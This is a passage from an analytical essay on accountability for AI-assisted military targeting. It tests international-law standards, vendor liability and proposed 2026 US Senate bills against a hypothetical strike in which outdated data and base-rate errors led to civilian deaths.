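Victims often have nowhere to bring such a claim. German courts rejected claims by relatives of people killed near Kunduz in 2009, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Governments also pay families after strikes without admitting they broke the law, which helps the families but doesn't establish what the army should have known.

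The gap may be widest with weapons that nobody supervises. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises an op-ed by its researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who argues that current treaty proposals do not solve the enforcement problem when human control is absent. He describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut two years earlier. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," a Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area. That is a boast when the area is a field full of soldiers, but if someone said it before launching the same swarm over a village, it would be strong evidence of knowledge, even though no person chose the individual victims.

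A state that supplies a targeting system knowing that the recipient will use it unlawfully may also be responsible for that help. Responsible Statecraft objects that arms sales agreements spread American and NATO doctrine on military AI to allied forces without the ethical oversight that supposedly limits it at home.

### Can a vendor be an accomplice?

The ICC tries only individuals, so a company's executives could face charges there, but not the company itself. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) raises the possibility of such charges against executives of companies that provide AI targeting systems.

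Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, people who supply the means for a crime are accomplices if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An executive who sells software for profit, indifferent to what the buyer does with it, may not have that purpose. A separate provision covers people who contribute to a group's crime knowing that the group intends to commit it. It could apply to an engineer who keeps adjusting a system for a unit she knows is striking civilians.

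Other courts have required less than purpose. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied Zyklon B to Auschwitz, because he knew that the SS was using the gas to kill people. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* points out that criminal participation is a broad concept. In one of its scenarios, people recognise a system's biases and potential for misuse but justify it on national security grounds, and a government then uses the output to detain members of a group arbitrarily.

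The law works badly if the vendor hides a fault. Suppose its engineers knew the software was nearly useless in districts with few fighters and did not tell the army. Their silence would help excuse the major, and if she committed no crime, they could not be her accomplices. Prosecutors could argue that the vendor committed the crime through her, which the Statute allows even if the person used is innocent. But they would have to show that somebody at the company controlled the attack and knew what it would do, which is unlikely.

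American civil law gives vendors a better incentive. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many lawsuits over designs that the government had approved. A contractor loses this protection if it failed to warn the government of a danger that it knew about and the government did not. Families abroad would face other obstacles in an American court, but the requirement to warn is sensible, and governments could write it into contracts for targeting software.

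### What would each test require?

An inquiry into whether the army had good grounds for claiming proportionality need not meet the standards of a criminal trial. Miller would examine whether commanders understood a weapon and communicated its limits, could restrict where and when it operated, and investigated unexpected results. The ICRC's "reasonably satisfied" wording and Dorsey's comparison of expected with actual harm can also serve as tests. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) turn to legislators, who can question Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians.

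Two U.S. Senate bills from June 2026 would create duties in American law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.

| Test | What must somebody show? | Who must show it? | From which records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's model | Commanders knew the limits and passed them on, set bounds and investigated surprises | The commander and higher command | Training files, test results, orders, investigation reports |
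| ICRC threshold | The user had good grounds, before the attack, to foresee its effects | The person who activates the weapon | Briefings, test conditions and intelligence from that time |
| Dorsey's comparison | Actual harm is close to expected harm on the same measures | Staff who assess strikes | Harm estimates and post-strike assessments |
| Questions from Congress | What the AI did and what protected civilians | Defense Department officials | Testimony, policies, system logs |
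| Schiff's bill | A named commander controlled the use of force within set limits | The department and that commander | Target-selection data, decision logic, operators' actions |
| Gillibrand's bill | A senior official approved this kind of use after testing and legal review | An official of at least under-secretary rank, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Test reports, lists of limitations and failure modes, logs |

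### Did the major know the limits?

Miller wants commanders to know how often a system mistook civilian objects for military targets in tests. The major knew that figure, 5%, but misunderstood it. She still meets the requirement as literally worded, so anyone who adopts the model should also require commanders to know what share of the system's flags in the area are wrong.

Miller's own example supports this addition. A commander has an autonomous anti-tank weapon that raises slightly more false alarms than a person would. She might use it on a stretch of road far from any town, at hours with little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep people out. Nearer the towns, she would need further controls or human supervision. The weapon's error rate is the same in both places, but her decision depends on who is there.

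The requirement to limit time and space does not help in the mechanic's case, because a strike on one house is already limited to one place and moment. The duty to investigate surprises is much more useful. Miller concedes that a commander is not liable for a truly unforeseeable action, but argues that an action can be unforeseeable only the first time it happens. Michael Meier, a US Army law-of-war adviser Miller interviewed, says that if accidents keep happening and nobody acts, the commander "will have a difficult time arguing that the problem is unforeseeable".

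Even the first error in the rear district was foreseeable from the army's own figures. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that in ordinary civil liability the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not exactly how it comes about, so an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the risk that its user accepts. IHL is not negligence law, but the reasoning fits this case. The major needed to foresee only that the system would flag many people like this mechanic, not that it would flag him in particular.

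Miller also thinks that investigators will need "understandable AI" to find out why a weapon did something unexpected, and that without it commanders may have to severely restrict the weapon or stop using it. But in the rear district, investigators could find the main fault with simple arithmetic.

### Was she reasonably satisfied?

The ICRC wrote its threshold for autonomous weapons, but it is easy to apply here by analogy. The major was sincerely satisfied that the man was a fighter, but not reasonably so, because she had not checked how common fighters were in the district or whether the count of residents was recent. She fails this test even if the strike happens to kill a fighter and nobody else, because the test depends only on the grounds she had at the time.

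But an army can reduce the threshold to a box on a form. The major could tick "reasonably satisfied" every night without understanding anything, and a lawyer reading the forms a year later would find them all in order. A better check, which would take a minute, would be to ask officers before they approve strikes from a new list how many of every hundred people flagged in the district are fighters. The major would have written 95, and anyone with the intelligence summary could have seen from that answer that she was not ready to judge the attack.

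### Did the harm match the estimate?

Dorsey's comparison reveals the outdated count, because the staff expected four bystanders to die and ten did. One such result might be bad luck, but if the same gap appears in strike after strike, the army must correct its estimates.

The comparison could miss the larger problem, that the target was misidentified. Suppose the count had been right and the strike had killed the mechanic and four relatives. If the assessment staff record him as a fighter because he was the approved target, they will count four civilian deaths, exactly as the army expected, even though the strike achieved nothing. Assessors therefore have to check who the target was, using evidence other than the original flag.

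Five honest investigations would probably be enough to show that the army's assumed accuracy rate did not hold in the rear district. Suppose the army assumed that 82% of flags there were right, as in the front-line district. If that were true, three or more of the first five targets would turn out to be civilians only about 4% of the time. At the rear district's real rate, it would happen about 87% of the time.

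The result of one strike is available before the next, so an officer who ignores it can be faulted without hindsight. The objection that comparing results with estimates judges officers with hindsight would hold if anyone used the ten deaths to prove that the major broke the law.

Finding people to do the work is a more practical difficulty. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that staff responsible for civilian harm had left their positions across the department. The lawmakers Crow and Warren wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the findings and cited public reports suggesting that about 90% of the civilian harm effort was gone.

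Outside evidence may not reach the army either. After the American attack on Venezuela in January, the monitoring group Airwars tried to send documentation of civilian casualties to US Southern Command. The Intercept (2026) reports that the command had no way to handle it. The Pentagon referred Airwars to its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff it had cut sharply. An army that never learns about the ten relatives will think its estimates were more accurate than they were.

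### What could Congress find out?

In March 2026, after the strike on the school in Minab, Democrats led by Representative Sara Jacobs asked Hegseth what part AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, according to Common Dreams. They also asked at what point people reviewed its output, whether Maven had identified the school, and whether a human had verified the target.

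In the mechanic's case, an official could truthfully offer the reassurance that an experienced major reviewed and approved the target, but that wouldn't show what she knew. More revealing questions are how many people flagged in the district later proved to be fighters, what evidence the major saw besides the flag, and when somebody last counted the residents. Lawfare similarly attributes the fault at Minab to the department's process for selecting targets, not to whether that process included AI.

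Officials can answer for a failed claim of proportionate use only if somebody recorded how AI was used. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Without a record of which targets the software flagged, nobody can calculate how often it was right.

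Governments also object that answers would help the enemy. Just Security notes that the Pentagon withheld the investigation report on the 2021 Kabul strike because it was classified. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a list of what confuses a sensor would help anyone trying to fool it, and even an error rate could show an enemy where the system works badly. But members of Congress can hear such details in closed session, and reviewers with security clearance can read the logs. The army could publish the share of flags that were correct after the fighting has moved on.

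### What would the bills change?

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills with the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill, as they stood in July. The two chambers usually vote on a compromise defence bill in December or January.

Schiff's bill would help investigators most if it applied to the mechanic's case. It would require the system to give operators timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of its data, which could have warned the major that the count was old. The department would also have to watch for changes in the operational environment that call for new testing or legal review, such as moving the software from the front line to the rear district.

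But the bill covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It would cover a program built into a weapon's targeting functions, but might not cover one that only ranks names for an officer. It also holds the "designated commander" accountable, meaning the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. That could be a general who has never heard of the district and is several ranks above the major who misread the 5%. Naming a senior officer gives that officer a reason to demand better information, but it does not ensure that whoever approves the strike receives it.

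Gillibrand's bill covers the software because it includes AI that recommends targets for lethal operations. Before deployment, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had documented the intended environments, known limitations, failure modes and assumptions. Whether the strike in the mechanic's case was within the approval depends on how that document describes the intended environments. If the description is "front-line districts where at least one resident in ten is a fighter", the strike was outside the approval. A 
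broader description, such as "contested areas", would put the same strike, with the same family killed, within it.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would let the defence secretary waive a ban on some autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances if their error rate is no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. This criterion is easier to pass than it sounds, because software can meet it even when most of the people it flags are civilians. Suppose analysts without software flag 90% of fighters and 8% of civilians. In the rear district, only about 19% of the people they flag would be fighters, compared with 27% for the software. Nearly three quarters of the software's flags would still be wrong. Its lower error rate is a reason to prefer it to analysts for the same task, but doesn't justify a strike based on its flag alone.

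The Senate's defence bill drops Slotkin's waiver and would require commanders or operators to understand "the operational context" of AI used in targeting, which the major did not understand. The House bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software that supports or materially influences decisions about using force. This would bring software like the major's under the directive for the first time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes an analyst who calls the extension a "big change".

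Both defence bills would also set up systems for recording AI failures or incidents. The mechanic's death might never be recorded, because the software flagged 5% of civilians, as it was built to do. Just Security found that most of the Senate proposals focus on technical failures and operational incidents, and that few specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too heavily on AI. None systematically requires a civilian harm assessment specific to AI.

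*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, published in Foreign Policy In Focus, instead proposes temporarily suspending a system in comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, without first requiring proof of a malfunction or a guilty officer. An enemy could try to disable a useful system with false reports, so someone independent would have to judge their credibility quickly. The army would lose little from a short suspension in the rear district, since most of its strikes there kill no fighters.

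### Where the verdicts differ

Changing one fact about the strike shows what each test can detect. In the middle column of the table, the resident count is correct, and four relatives die. In the last column, the major has read reports showing that most of the earlier targets were civilians, and approves a tenth strike anyway.

| Test | The strike as it happened | Resident count correct | Tenth strike, after bad reports |
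|---|---|---|---|
| ICC offence of excessive harm | Probably no conviction | Probably no conviction | Conviction possible but difficult |
| Miller's model, read literally | The major passes on knowing the error rate | Same | Fails, because nobody acted on the reports |
| ICRC threshold | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Dorsey's comparison, harm only | Shows a gap of six deaths | Shows no gap if staff record the mechanic as a fighter | Depends on the count |
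| "Did a human verify the target?" | An official could say yes | Same | Same |
| Gillibrand's bill | Depends on the approved environments | Same | Requires monitoring that should detect the pattern |
| No more errors than trained people | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Civilian stop rule | Suspends the system | Suspends the system | Should have suspended it earlier |

The ICRC threshold is the only test that the strike fails in every version, because it alone depends on whether the major had good grounds at the time. It is also the hardest to check from outside, since her grounds are partly in her head. Dorsey's comparison uses numbers that an outsider could audit, but it can give a useless strike a perfect score. An army would learn more from using both than from using either alone, particularly if officers wrote down, before seeing the results, their estimate of how many flags were right.

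### Would the tests punish armies that keep records?

A careful army that calculates the 27% figure and writes it down gives a prosecutor proof of knowledge, which the most serious offences require. Because a careless army that never calculated it can honestly say it didn't know, a sensible legal adviser might tell the staff not to calculate the figure at all.

One remedy is to make missing records count against the army. If the state cannot show who reviewed the target or how old the data were, a court hearing a compensation claim could presume that nobody made the checks. The same presumption would be unfair in a criminal trial, because it could send the major to prison when somebody else deleted the log.

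After a serious military air crash, the US armed forces can run a confidential safety investigation, so that witnesses speak freely, alongside a separate legal one. Investigators of mistaken strikes could do the same. Officers could tell a safety board that they had misread the 5% figure, and the board could warn every other unit that week without passing the officers' statements to a prosecutor. Both investigations would still have the logs, test results and resident counts, so officers could not hide that evidence by confessing to the safety board first.
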